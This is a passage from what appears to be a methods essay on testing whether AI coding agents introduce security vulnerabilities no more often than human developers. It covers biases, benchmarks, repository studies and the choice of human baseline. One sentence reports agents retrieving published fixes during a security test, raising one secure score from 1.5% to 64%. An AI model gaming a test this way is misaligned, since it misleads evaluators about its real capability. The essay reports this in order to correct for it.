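The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. All of these models are old or small by current standards, and they wrote each function in a single attempt and, unlike an agent, could not run tests. The figures therefore don't show how today's agents would perform, but the method could easily be repeated with one.

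The samples are so large that a simple 95% interval for the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human code in Python runs only from 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Any serious error in this estimate must therefore come from bias rather than chance.

Survivor bias makes developers look safer in Improta and colleagues' comparison of human and model functions than they are when they write new code. The human Python and Java functions come from a collection that favours popular projects. By the time anyone collected them, reviewers may have rejected the first attempt, users may have reported problems, and maintainers may have fixed or deleted the worst code. The model's functions are first drafts that nobody has corrected. Differences between the two may therefore reflect this history as well as who wrote the code, although Improta and colleagues argue that because each pair of functions does the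 same job, any difference is "attributable to authorship".

Suppose that developers introduce a vulnerability in 10% of first drafts, and that review and later fixes repair 40% of the affected functions. The published code then has a vulnerability rate of 6%. A model whose first drafts have a rate of 8% looks a third worse than the developers, although its first drafts were safer than theirs. The same review and fixes would have reduced its rate to 4.8%.

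Nobody has measured how much repair the functions in these two studies had received, but we can calculate how much would explain the gaps. In Python, human first drafts would have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate if later repairs had removed the flaws from 31% of the affected functions, which seems quite possible. In Java, repairs would have had to fix 63% of the affected functions to explain the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 85% to explain the gap with DeepSeek-Coder. Survivor bias is a less convincing explanation there, at least on its own.

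In C, Qwen's code triggered fewer warnings than the human code, even though survivor bias favours the humans. Part of this gap is an artefact, because 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or malformed, and the scanner cannot find flaws in such functions. Qwen's warning rate is still lower when they are excluded from both sides, at roughly 8.0% compared with 9.3% for the humans. The human C code also had more high-severity warnings than any model's code, mostly for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

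Another bias favours the models. The human functions were about twice as long as the models', averaging 12.8 lines against 6.6 in Python and 26.4 against 11.4 in C. Improta and colleagues suggest that the extra lines handle errors and unusual inputs that the models ignored. A function that does less has fewer places for a flaw, and neither study checked whether the models' functions worked. The two biases have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

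### Tasks chosen because a model failed

Improta and colleagues also released CQBench, a benchmark of tasks selected for the models' failures instead of the humans'. A task qualifies if at least two of the three models produced several flaws on it, including a type of flaw they shared. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of these tasks. Its code triggered a security warning in 30.2% of them, versus 22.7% for the human code. Treating the two sets of functions as independent samples gives a difference of 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 12.5.

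Opus 4.8, a recent model, looks less secure than developers here, but the choice of tasks probably exaggerates the gap. The tasks were chosen because older models failed them, so if Opus 4.8 shares those models' weaknesses, it will produce flaws more often on these tasks than in ordinary work. It seems to share some, because on 63% of the tasks it produced the same type of flaw that had qualified the task for inclusion. Improta and colleagues do not generalise the benchmark's rates to ordinary tasks. The human code in CQBench also has the survivor bias of the collection it came from.

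The human results also suggest that some tasks are riskier than others for both humans and models, and that real tasks are far from the equal-risk extreme. Nobody chose these tasks because of human mistakes, yet the human code triggered security warnings in 15.5% of the Python tasks, 12.5% of the Java tasks and 40% of the C tasks. Those rates are about three to four and a half times as high as in the full collection. Some of the difference is probably due to length, since the researchers excluded trivial functions.

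### Code the model may have seen before

Language models are trained on huge amounts of public code, which probably includes much of the code in these tests. A model may then reproduce an answer it was trained on instead of working one out, a problem called training-data leakage.

Improta and colleagues note that leakage would make a model's code look more like the human version. They consider this bias conservative because they were looking for differences and found large ones. In a non-inferiority study, the same bias would be dangerous because it would help a worse agent pass.

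In tests built from past mistakes, leakage could bias the result in either direction, because the model may have seen the vulnerable version, the repaired version or both. In Asare and colleagues' study, 66 of Copilot's 153 suggestions exactly matched one of the two versions. The researchers doubted that copying could explain all the matches, because GitHub had reported that Copilot copies long passages from its training data only about 1% of the time. They could not check this without access to the training data. Copilot also wrote the fix more often for newer vulnerabilities, in 16% of cases from 2017 and 41% from 2019, and it is not clear why.

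Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test. Compagna found that some agents had retrieved published fixes. In the most extreme case, this raised the secure score from 1.5% to 64% before Endor Labs corrected for it.

Using tasks that nobody has solved yet, such as features an organisation is about to build, is the most reliable way to ensure that neither the model nor the developers have seen the answers.

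### Fresh developers and unselected tasks

The simplest way to fix a benchmark built from human failures is to give the same tasks to newly recruited developers. Their results replace the meaningless 100% with a real estimate of p_H on those tasks. Faulty scoring would also no longer count only against the agents, because the developers would fail the faulty tests too. Compagna found that 21 of the 200 SusVibes tasks had security tests that a secure answer could fail, for instance because the test required the exact wording of an error message.

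Asare and colleagues called for a study in which developers do risky tasks with and without AI, and later ran the small experiment with 25 participants. No comparable study exists for SecureVibeBench or SusVibes. Running one would be expensive, since the average SecureVibeBench project has more than 2,800 files and the average SusVibes solution is 175 lines long.

Even with fresh developers, a comparison on only the tasks that the original developers failed can give the wrong result for ordinary work. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard tasks, the agent fails 30% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones, while developers fail 41% and 1%. On the 50 tasks that the original developers failed, the agent would fail about 13 and fresh developers about 17, so the agent would look safer. Over all 1,000 tasks, however, the agent would fail 75 and developers 50. The results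 differ because most of the 50 tasks are hard, and the agent does better than developers on hard tasks but worse on easy ones.

The researchers therefore need to sample tasks without regard to how anyone performed on them. They could take every feature request from a given month, or a random sample of the changes made to a project over a year. For past changes, they can use the code that the developers first submitted as the human side of the comparison. They would then have to search that code for vulnerabilities as thoroughly as they search the agent's. If they relied on public lists of known vulnerabilities, they would miss every human flaw that nobody had yet discovered, and the developers' code would look more secure than it is.

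This kind of sampling requires more tasks because most produce no vulnerability. At a rate of 5%, it takes 1,000 tasks to see 50 failures, whereas every task in a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities is already a failure. Researchers can find failures with fewer tasks by including a larger share of tasks that look risky in advance, such as changes to a login system or code that reads untrusted files. This does not bias the comparison, provided that they choose the tasks before seeing any results and weight them afterwards.

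In the example, they could test 100 hard tasks and only 100 of the easy ones, then weight the hard tasks at 10% and the easy tasks at 90% to match their shares of the real work. The expected rates would be 7.5% for the agent and 5% for the developers, the same as if both had done all 1,000 tasks.

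## Comparisons of agent and human code in real repositories

Public repositories now contain hundreds of thousands of changes written by coding agents, often alongside people's changes to the same projects. Researchers can compare the two without recruiting developers or inventing tasks, and the work has not been selected for past failures. However, the work was not randomly assigned to agents or people, and it is often unclear whether an agent or a person wrote a given change.

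### Five agents in popular projects

Much of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of PRs that coding agents opened on GitHub. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that the full release contains 930,292 agent PRs in 116,211 repositories. Most researchers use a subset of 33,596 PRs by five agents in 2,807 fairly popular repositories between December 2024 and July 2025.

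In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Obada Kraishan compared these agent PRs with 4,027 human PRs from the same period, drawn from 810 repositories that had also received agent PRs. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 PRs containing Python, JavaScript or TypeScript for text patterns that suggest one of eight CWE types. Each match is a security smell, which may not be an actual vulnerability. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human PRs, an odds ratio of 0.63 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.85). Passwords and keys written into the code account for much of the gap, appearing in 0.9% of agent PRs and 2.2% of human PRs.

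Kraishan did not set a margin, but the published rates can be read as non-inferiority results. The table shows this reading for the pooled agents and for three of the five individual agents, using the simple interval formula and the earlier example margin of 3 percentage points.

| Group | PRs checked | PRs with a smell | Difference from humans in points (95% interval) | Conclusion when M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
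| All five agents | 7,708 | 2.9% | −1.7 (−2.9 to −0.5) | Non-inferior, and better |
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.8) | Non-inferior, and better |
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | −3.0 (−4.6 to −1.4) | Non-inferior, and better |
| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 4.9 (1.0 to 8.8) | Worse, and non-inferiority not shown |

An organisation that saw only the pooled result might conclude that coding agents are safer than developers and adopt Claude Code, whose PRs had smells about twice as often as the human ones. Claude Code supplied only 3% of the agent PRs that Kraishan checked, so it hardly affected the pooled rate. Even if all 241 of its PRs had contained a smell, the pooled rate would have been 5.7%, the upper limit of the interval would have been 2.4 points, and agents as a group would still have passed. A non-inferiority study therefore needs a separate test, with a large enough sample,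 for each agent the organisation might use.

Claude Code's result may have more to do with the size of its PRs than with the quality of its code. Its median PR changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans and between 61 and 96 for the other agents, and a longer change has more places for a smell. Kraishan also compared smells per 100 added lines, but this removes very little of the effect of length. The effect size is the chance that a random agent PR has a higher density of smells than a random human PR, minus the chance of the reverse. More than 90% of PRs in both groups had no smells, so the effect size mostly depends on whether a PR has any. For Claude Code it was 0.05, almost exactly the gap between the shares of PRs with smells, which were 9.5% for Claude Code and 4.6% for humans. The agents were mid-2025 versions, so the ranking doesn't show which agent is safest now.

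### Two studies with worse results for agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of nearly 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and tracks which lines of the resulting code came from the agent. The figures here come from the September version of the dataset, which is larger than the first release in April 2026. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the new security findings.

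| Who wrote the commit | New findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 0.47 |

The rate for commits written almost wholly by agents was about 3.8 times the human-only rate. This gap is too large to ignore, but it is a raw comparison. Baumann and colleagues give no confidence interval and do not match the commits by repository or task. A single rule produced 33% of all findings. It flags automated workflows that refer to someone else's code by a movable label instead of a fixed version, which lets the owner of that code change what the workflow runs. If people often ask agents to set up automated workflows, agents will trigger this rule more often even if they write the workflows no worse than developers do.

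The human-only rate is also uncertain. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so agent-written commits can have made up no more than about 6% of the added lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions. If some of the other commits added long data files or generated code, those lines would lower the human rate without showing that people write safer code.

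Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, also used Semgrep but adjusted for the repository and each file's role, such as source code or tests. They studied commits merged into 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per line as human commits (95% interval 1.08 to 1.21), and 1.51 times as many high-severity findings (1.33 to 1.70). Agents also added dependencies with known vulnerabilities at 1.10 times the human rate (1.06 to 1.15).

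The FDA once used a margin of 1.3 for heart risks in diabetes drugs. Under that margin, the agents would be non-inferior on all findings, where the upper limit of the ratio is 1.21, even though they are measurably worse. On high-severity findings, even the lower limit is above 1.3, so the agents would be worse by more than the margin. Somebody who waited to see the data before choosing whether to count all findings or only high-severity ones could therefore get either answer.

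### Shares of vulnerabilities are not rates

The shares of vulnerabilities attributed to AI and to humans cannot show whether AI code is riskier than human code. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector that guesses from the code whether AI wrote it. They applied it to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They attributed over 75% of the vulnerabilities to humans, but the AI share was higher for some types, including 50.7% for one weakness in escaping output (CWE-1236) and 43.1% for weak password hashing (CWE-916).

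A figure of 50.7% does not mean that half of AI-written code has the weakness, or that AI is more likely than a developer to introduce it. It is the share of known cases that the detector attributed to AI. To turn such a share into a comparison of rates, we also need to know how much of the relevant code AI wrote. If s is the AI share of the vulnerabilities and a is the AI share of the code, the AI rate divided by the human rate is:

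[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]

Comparing the vulnerability rates of AI and human code requires knowing how much of the code each wrote. Suppose AI introduced 20% of the vulnerabilities. Its rate per unit of code would be 2.25 times the human rate if it wrote 10% of the code, but only 0.375 times the human rate if it wrote 40%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote from 25% of files in Java to 45% in TypeScript. But these estimates come from different code than the vulnerabilities do, and their AI-code detector is not accurate enough for either purpose. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI files, it was right 72% of the time, and its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. In real projects it labelled only 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written, so it might have given the same results if AI had written none of them.

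### Why the results disagree

The three studies that do compare rates differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| | *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Xia and Miller | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | PR with at least one smell | Findings per changed line | Findings per added line |
| Detector | Text patterns for eight CWE types | Semgrep | Semgrep |
| Stage | Proposed, merged or not | Merged | Committed |
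| Projects | Over 100 stars | 182 with regular agent use | Over 700 whose developers chose to share sessions |
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | May 2025 to May 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Agents compared with humans | 0.63 times the odds | 1.14 times the rate | 3.8 times the rate |

When flaws cluster in a few changes, the result of a comparison can depend on whether it counts flawed changes or individual flaws. Suppose an agent and a developer each make ten changes. The agent introduces ten flaws, all in one change, and the developer introduces two, in separate changes. The agent has the lower share of flawed changes, 10% against 20%, but it has introduced five times as many flaws.

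The choice of detector may matter even more. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) used a language model to look for security smells in 4,022 agent PRs from AIDev, which Kraishan also used. It found at least one smell in 38.9% of the PRs, compared with Kraishan's 2.9%. The study concentrated on files where a mistake could do serious damage, which explains part of the difference. But 82.3% of the smells it found concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, meaning the outside code that a project relies on. Kraishan's eight patterns do not cover this category, which includes the rule about movable labels that produced a third of the findings in SWE-chat. If agents handle passwords well but supply chain integrity poorly, both detectors could be accurate for the categories they cover.

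The studies also tested different agents. Codex wrote 59% of the agent PRs that Kraishan checked for smells, whereas 69% of the SWE-chat data came from Claude Code. Claude Code also did worse than humans in Kraishan's study, so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest.

The kind of agent work researchers find depends on whether they search PRs or commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found almost entirely different groups of agents with the two methods. The PRs were mostly new features, while the commits were mostly maintenance. Kraishan started from PRs, while the two studies with worse results for agents counted commits.

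Both studies used Semgrep, so the choice of scanner cannot explain the gap between ratios of 1.14 and 3.8. The adjustment for repository and file role probably explains some of it. Differences in the developers may explain more, since the SWE-chat users were early adopters of a new tool, and 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the tool's maker. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% to over 50% over the months the dataset covers, and people may have checked the code less carefully as they delegated more. None of the three studies can separate these explanations.

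### People choose the agent's tasks

The comparison of pull requests in *Not All Agents Are Equal* could favour agents either because they write cautious code or because people give them small, well-defined tasks. Kraishan names both possibilities and notes that the data cannot distinguish them. A larger sample would not remove this confounding.

The best illustration of how much the task can matter comes from a study of sustainability smells, not security flaws. These smells are signs of wasted computing resources or poor organisation, such as oversized servers or logs kept forever. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) looked for them in PRs to files that set up cloud servers, networks and access rights. About 40% of PRs that created new infrastructure introduced a smell, whether an agent or a human wrote them. The figure was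 never above 2.7% for changes to existing settings, fixes and upgrades. Agents that openly identified themselves also created new infrastructure more often, in 34.0% of their PRs compared with 21.4% of human PRs.

Suppose every creation task has a 40% risk of introducing a smell and every other task a 3% risk, no matter who does it. With those shares of creation tasks, the agents would introduce a smell in 15.6% of PRs and the humans in 10.9%. The agents would look nearly 5 points worse and would fail a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, even though they are as good as the humans at every task. If people gave the agents fewer creation tasks, say 10%, the agents' rate would be 6.7% and they would look about 4 points safer than the humans.

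The people behind agent and human PRs also differ. In Russo's sample from AIDev, project owners and members started at least 43.8% of the agent PRs but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. Agents may therefore benefit from instructions from people who know the project well, while the human group includes more people from outside the core team.

### What matching can correct

Researchers can reduce confounding by matching each agent change with a similar human change. Barrak and colleagues provide a good model. They paired each agent PR with the human PR closest to it in time from the same repository, within 90 days, and preferred one of similar size. They used each human PR only once and took at most 20 pairs from a repository so that a few busy projects could not dominate the sample. The median gap within pairs was 7 days, and 74% of pairs were in the same size class.

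The researchers then ran their detector on the files before and after each change, to avoid attributing existing smells to the agent or human developer who made the change. Two of them checked 116 of the detected smells without knowing who had written the code, and confirmed 114. This shows that the detector raised few false alarms, but not how many smells it missed.

In the main analysis of 2,645 pairs, the agent PR introduced a smell in 10.4% of pairs and the human PR in 10.3%. Most of the information in a matched study comes from the pairs in which only one side has the outcome. Only the agent introduced a smell in 179 pairs and only the human did in 176, giving a paired odds ratio of 1.02 (179/176; 95% interval 0.83 to 1.25). Resampling whole repositories to allow for similarities between pairs from the same project widened the interval slightly, to 0.80 to 1.28.

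For a margin in percentage points, we need the difference between the two rates. If b is the number of pairs in which only the agent has the outcome, c the number in which only the human has it, and n the total number of pairs, the interval is approximately:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

Here the difference is 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.5 before adjusting for similarities within repositories. With a margin of 3 points fixed in advance, this would have been a clear non-inferiority result for sustainability smells. It is not evidence about vulnerabilities, because an agent can organise its files well and still leave a database open to the internet.

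Pooling is also a problem here. In 2,294 of the pairs, a developer or a bot had submitted the PR, and the agent could be identified only from traces in the commits. Only 351 pairs involved agents that openly identified themselves, and these agents may work with less supervision from a developer. In those pairs, the agent introduced a smell in 15.1% of cases and the human in 13.1%. The same formula gives an interval for the difference of −2.6 to 6.6 percentage points, so non-inferiority would not be shown for these agents.

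Barrak and colleagues used something close to a non-inferiority margin for a separate question, how often maintainers accepted the PRs. They called agent acceptance "comparable" when the 95% interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points from human PRs in the same repository. The rule has the right form, but they chose it after examining the results and describe it as exploratory.

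Matching by repository removes differences in programming language, coding standards and how risky the project is. This was important in Barrak and colleagues' data, where pairs in which both PRs introduced a smell were 3.4 times as common as expected by chance. Matching by time keeps the two changes at a similar stage of the project. Neither ensures that the tasks are alike. On the same day in the same repository, an agent may correct a spelling mistake while a developer rewrites the login system. Barrak and colleagues checked for this by also comparing PRs that made the same type of change, and the difference remained small, at −1.0 points (−2.5 to 0.6). But changes of the same type can still differ greatly in difficulty, even when both add a new database server.

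Kraishan's matching is looser. All the human PRs came from repositories that agents also used, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent PRs came from repositories with human PRs. The published rates and interval are consistent with a comparison that also includes the agent PRs from all the other repositories. A stricter analysis would keep only the shared repositories and compare agents with humans within each one.

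Matching pull requests (PRs) by size can introduce a bias, because the agent partly determines the size. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines for a task that a developer would finish in 100, and both introduce vulnerabilities at the same rate per line. The agent then introduces twice as many vulnerabilities per task. If researchers compare its PR with a 200-line human PR, which probably handled a larger task, the difference disappears. They should match on facts settled before anyone wrote code, such as the task description and the part of the system the task affects.

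Researchers can also test whether the matching worked. Russo took an analysis of how long PRs wait for a decision and repeated it with PR size as the outcome. Review could not yet have affected PR size, but part of the same pattern appeared. A security study could compare the number of past vulnerabilities in the files that agents and humans went on to edit. If the agents' files had far fewer, the two groups were not doing comparable work.

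### Agent code in the human group

Matching only helps if people wrote the changes in the human group. Barrak and colleagues first removed PRs opened by automation bots, such as programs that update dependencies, which made up about a third of the seemingly human PRs. Of the remaining PRs, 12.3% contained traces of a coding agent, such as a commit line naming Claude as co-author. Developers had submitted most of these under their own names, so a study that classified PRs by account name would have put them in the human group.

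Let c now be the share of the human group that agents wrote. If this hidden agent code is as risky as the code in the agent group, the human group's observed rate is (1 − c)p_H + c·p_A. The observed difference is then:

p_A − [(1 − c)p_H + c·p_A] = (1 − c)(p_A − p_H)

The true difference therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − c. Suppose the true rate is 14% for the agent and 10% for the developers, and the margin is 3 percentage points.

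| Share of the human group written by agents | Observed human rate | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 4.0 points |
| 12.3% | 10.5% | 3.5 points |
| 30% | 11.2% | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 12.0% | 2.0 points |

If an agent is 4 points worse than human developers, the observed difference falls below the 3-point margin once agents have written more than a quarter of the changes in the human group. With half the group contaminated and 10,000 changes on each side, the confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.9 points, and the agent would pass. If the researchers know the contaminated share, c, they can correct for this by comparing the interval's upper limit with (1 − c)M instead of the full margin, M. In this example, the corrected margin would be 1.5 points and the agent would fail.

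The agent group can also contain human code. Barrak and colleagues counted a PR as agent work if at least one commit carried a trace of an agent, and Sakib and colleagues found that human collaborators introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked passwords and keys in agent PRs. If humans wrote a share d of the agent group's code, and that code is as risky as other human code, the factor becomes 1 − c − d.

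In practice, c is hard to know because many agents leave no trace. Developers can switch off the traces in an agent's settings, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains, or paste the agent's code into their own commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that more than 40% of projects with some sign of coding agents have no sign of them in their commits, although some of these projects may have stopped using agents. The 12.3% is therefore a minimum. If only half of the agent PRs in the human group have traces, removing those PRs still leaves a group that is 14% agent-written.

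The problem is probably smaller in Kraishan's data, which ends in July 2025. In the infrastructure projects, agents opened fewer than 100 PRs a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. Researchers could get a cleaner human group by using code from before agents were common, but the projects, tasks and security tools would then differ between the groups.

*Agent or Human?* (2026) recommends recording who wrote each change at the time of the commit, because later detection cannot recover a signature that someone has removed. An organisation can do this in its own repositories more easily than researchers can on GitHub. It can log every agent session from the start of the study and require developers to declare any other AI use. It will then know roughly how much of the human group's code came from agents before it compares the two rates.

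## Choosing the human comparator

Even with a complete record of who wrote each change, investigators still have to choose which developers the agent must match. An agent that introduces a vulnerability in 7% of tasks would be worse than a security specialist who does so in 2%, but better than a contractor who does so in 12%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can give the impression that people have one standard level of ability, when their abilities differ widely from one skill to another.

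An organisation needs a human comparator that fits the decision it is about to make, and general guidance on human baselines does not provide one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits the paper's purpose of measuring how close AI comes to human ability in general, but few of those adults could build a login system.

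| Comparator | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Average professional developer | Whether to make or accept a general claim about an agent, for example in its maker's advertising |
| Security-trained expert | Whether the agent may do work normally reserved for experts, such as encryption |
| Student or freelancer | Whether to give the agent work that would otherwise go to people like them |
| Developer using an assistant | Whether to go from assisted coding to handing over whole tasks |
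| Replacement-level baseline | Whether to use the agent for a particular stream of work |

### Whoever would have done the work

The idea of a replacement level comes from baseball statistics. When a team loses a player, it gets whoever is available at little cost, usually someone below the league average. Analysts therefore set the replacement level at the performance of such a substitute, rather than at the league average, and measure a player's value to the team by the runs or wins the player adds above that level.

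A replacement-level baseline for a coding agent is whoever would have done the work if the organisation had not used the agent. In software this person may be a senior employee, so the baseline is not necessarily below average. There may also be no such person, because many organisations have tasks they never get round to.

Suppose an organisation has 100 tasks for the next three months. Without the agent, the work would be split like this:

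| Who would do the work | Tasks | Vulnerability rate | Expected vulnerable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 4% | 2.0 |
| Contractors | 30 | 8% | 2.4 |
| Nobody | 20 | None | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 4.4 |

The baseline is 4.4 vulnerable changes per 100 tasks, or 5.5% of the 80 changes that people would write. An agent would do all 100 tasks, so if 5% of its changes were vulnerable, it would introduce 5 vulnerable changes. The agent would be worse than the baseline per task (5 versus 4.4 per 100) but better per change (5% versus 5.5%).

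The whole increase comes from the 20 extra tasks. On the 80 tasks that people would have done, the agent introduces 4 vulnerable changes, compared with 4.4 for people, but it introduces one more on the extra tasks. An organisation that wants to limit the total number of flaws in its systems should compare the agent with the human total of 4.4. If it would accept the usual risk of new code in return for 20 more finished tasks, it can use the human rate of 5.5%. It has to choose before the study, since the choice could decide whether the agent passes.

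Counting the 20 undone tasks as free of vulnerabilities is correct because nobody wrote code that could add a flaw. It would be wrong for tasks that an agent fails to finish and a developer then has to complete. If an undone task would have fixed an existing flaw, the organisation remains exposed. A count of new vulnerabilities does not include this exposure, so the researchers should report such tasks separately.

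The example also suggests that using the agent only for the contractors' tasks would be better than using it for everything. The agent would introduce 1.5 vulnerable changes in the contractors' 30 tasks instead of their 2.4, but 2.5 in the employees' 50 tasks instead of their 2. But this assumes that the two groups' tasks are equally risky. If contractors have a rate of 8% only because they get harder work, the agent's rate on that work would probably be above 5% too.

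Random assignment removes the need to assume who would otherwise have done the work. The organisation can randomly send each task either to the agent or through its usual process, in which a manager gives it to an employee or a contractor, or leaves it in the backlog. If, before each assignment, the manager records who would probably do the task, the researchers can compare the agent with employees and contractors separately.

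### Students, freelancers and company developers

Employees are expensive to recruit for an outside study, so researchers often use students or freelancers instead. The best evidence on whether these groups can stand in for employees comes from a series of University of Bonn experiments on password storage. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports results for 40 computer science students, 43 freelancers and 36 company developers. All of them wrote Java code for the registration step of a social network. About half were told to store passwords securely, and the others received instructions that did not mention security.

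The company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose better settings for password storage than students or freelancers. But telling participants to store passwords securely helped all three groups. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) later reviewed this work in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* and concluded that students are suitable for research on relative effects, such as whether a tool or an instruction improves security.

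That conclusion supports using students in experiments like *Lost at C*, where both groups were students and only one had an assistant, but it doesn't support comparing an agent with students. Suppose the vulnerability rate is 14% for the agent, 15% for students and 8% for the organisation's employees, and the margin is 3 percentage points. With enough tasks, the agent would be found non-inferior to the students, although its rate is 6 points higher than that of the employees whose work it would take over.

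It is unclear whether freelancers are a better substitute than students. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up company and hired freelancers online, because many students in the earlier experiments had said they would have been more careful when working for a real employer. Among participants whose instructions did not mention security, 4 of 22 freelancers stored passwords securely in their first submission, compared with none of 20 students. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe the two groups as similar. But a 95% interval suited to small samples puts the freelancers' rate of secure storage anywhere from about 1 percentage point below the students' to 39 points above it, so the freelancers may have been much more likely to store passwords securely.

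The instructions mattered more than who received them. Of the 21 freelancers told to store passwords securely, 13 (62%) did so in their first submission, compared with 18% of those not told to. That 44-point gap is far larger than any reasonable non-inferiority margin. Andročec found that agents also respond to such instructions. If only one side's instructions mention security, the study partly measures the effect of the instructions. That is acceptable only if the organisation will work that way in practice, for example by attaching a security paragraph to every request it sends to the agent.

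Researchers who use freelancers can probably recruit them openly. The Bonn team repeated the freelancer experiment without the fake company, and Naiakshina and colleagues report no significant difference, though that does not prove the two methods equivalent.

The recruitment source may also matter. Kaur, Amft and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies*, surveyed 706 people from six sources. Computer science students and users of Prolific, a website for finding study participants, reported the least experience with security tasks. The researchers recommend Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for practical coding studies.

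These are self-reports, which can be badly wrong about security. In the Bonn experiment, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks them to, but 14 of them had first handed in an insecure solution. A short coding test would be a safer way to select participants than a questionnaire, as long as the researchers don't select people more skilled than those the agent would replace.

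### When ordinary practice is not good enough

A comparator that accurately represents human work may still be a bad standard. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), only 38% of developers remembered to hash passwords and 14% to salt them, though both are basic precautions. Hashing turns a password into a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, and salting adds extra characters first so that identical passwords produce different values. An agent that skipped hashing 60% of the time would be no worse than these developers, but no organisation should want its customers' passwords stored that way.

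One response is to compare the agent with a security-trained expert, but rejecting the agent does not put an expert in its place. Suppose the vulnerability rate is 2% for experts, 8% for the contractors who would otherwise do the work, and 5.5% for the agent. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the agent fails against the experts, so the organisation keeps using the contractors and ends up with more vulnerabilities than if it had adopted the agent. An expert comparator makes sense only where an expert would otherwise do the work or the organisation is prepared to hire one.

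A better response is to keep the replacement-level baseline, which shows whether adopting the agent would make security worse, and add an absolute ceiling on the agent's rate to show whether the resulting code is safe enough to use. If the agent passes against the baseline but exceeds the ceiling, the existing human process probably exceeds it too, and the organisation should improve that process whatever it decides about the agent.

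Researchers can also make the standard stricter unintentionally by using the best of several human attempts as the baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the better attempt. This is a reasonable way to test whether AI can match strong human work, but in a security study it would produce a vulnerability rate that no team achieves. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of introducing a vulnerability in a task, both will do so in only 1% of tasks, so using the more secure attempt would lower the baseline rate from 10% to 1%. Researchers who collect several attempts at a task should average the results.

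### Developers who already use AI

Unaided developers are hard to recruit, as METR found, and they may no longer be anyone's real alternative to an agent. An organisation whose developers use assistants every day will still let them do so if it decides against an agent, so its replacement-level baseline is developers with their usual tools.

Some recent benchmarks already allow AI in the human group. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. On most tasks, the AI system scored below the better of the two human attempts. Because the participants could use a coding agent, the benchmark doesn't compare the system with people working alone. The AI's score was also the average of three successful builds, excluding any that failed.

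*TasteVal* used a narrower rule. Its experts had the same AI coder as the systems under test, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, the skills the benchmark measured. This separation is harder in a study of code security because developers make many security decisions in the code itself. A workable version would let people use an assistant that suggests code, but not an agent that completes the task for them.

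*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving humans and AI the same external tools. A study meant to inform a deployment decision should instead give each side the tools it would have in practice. If developers can use a security scanner that the agent cannot run, removing it to equalize conditions would make the study less relevant.

However, the more work developers hand to AI, the less a comparison with them shows whether the agent is as safe as a person. If they give half of their tasks to the same agent and submit the results unchanged, the measured difference halves, just as it does with hidden agent use in public repositories. If they gave it every task, the difference would be zero however insecure the agent's code was. In public repositories this shrinkage is a bias, but here the smaller difference correctly measures what would change if the organisation gave the agent all the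 tasks.

Most organisations should now compare the agent with developers who use a coding assistant, because that is the alternative they have. They should state the result in those terms, as "no worse than our developers using this assistant", and name the assistant's version. An absolute ceiling is more important with this comparator, which can drift as the tools change. If the organisation can recruit a small group of unaided developers, including them would also help show how far the assisted developers' rate has already moved from the unaided rate.

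### Reviewers belong in the comparison

Users are exposed to the code that remains after review. The study should therefore compare the agent plus its review with the developers plus theirs. If d is the share of first drafts with a vulnerability and k is the share of those drafts that reviewers catch and repair, the rate after review is:

d(1 − k)

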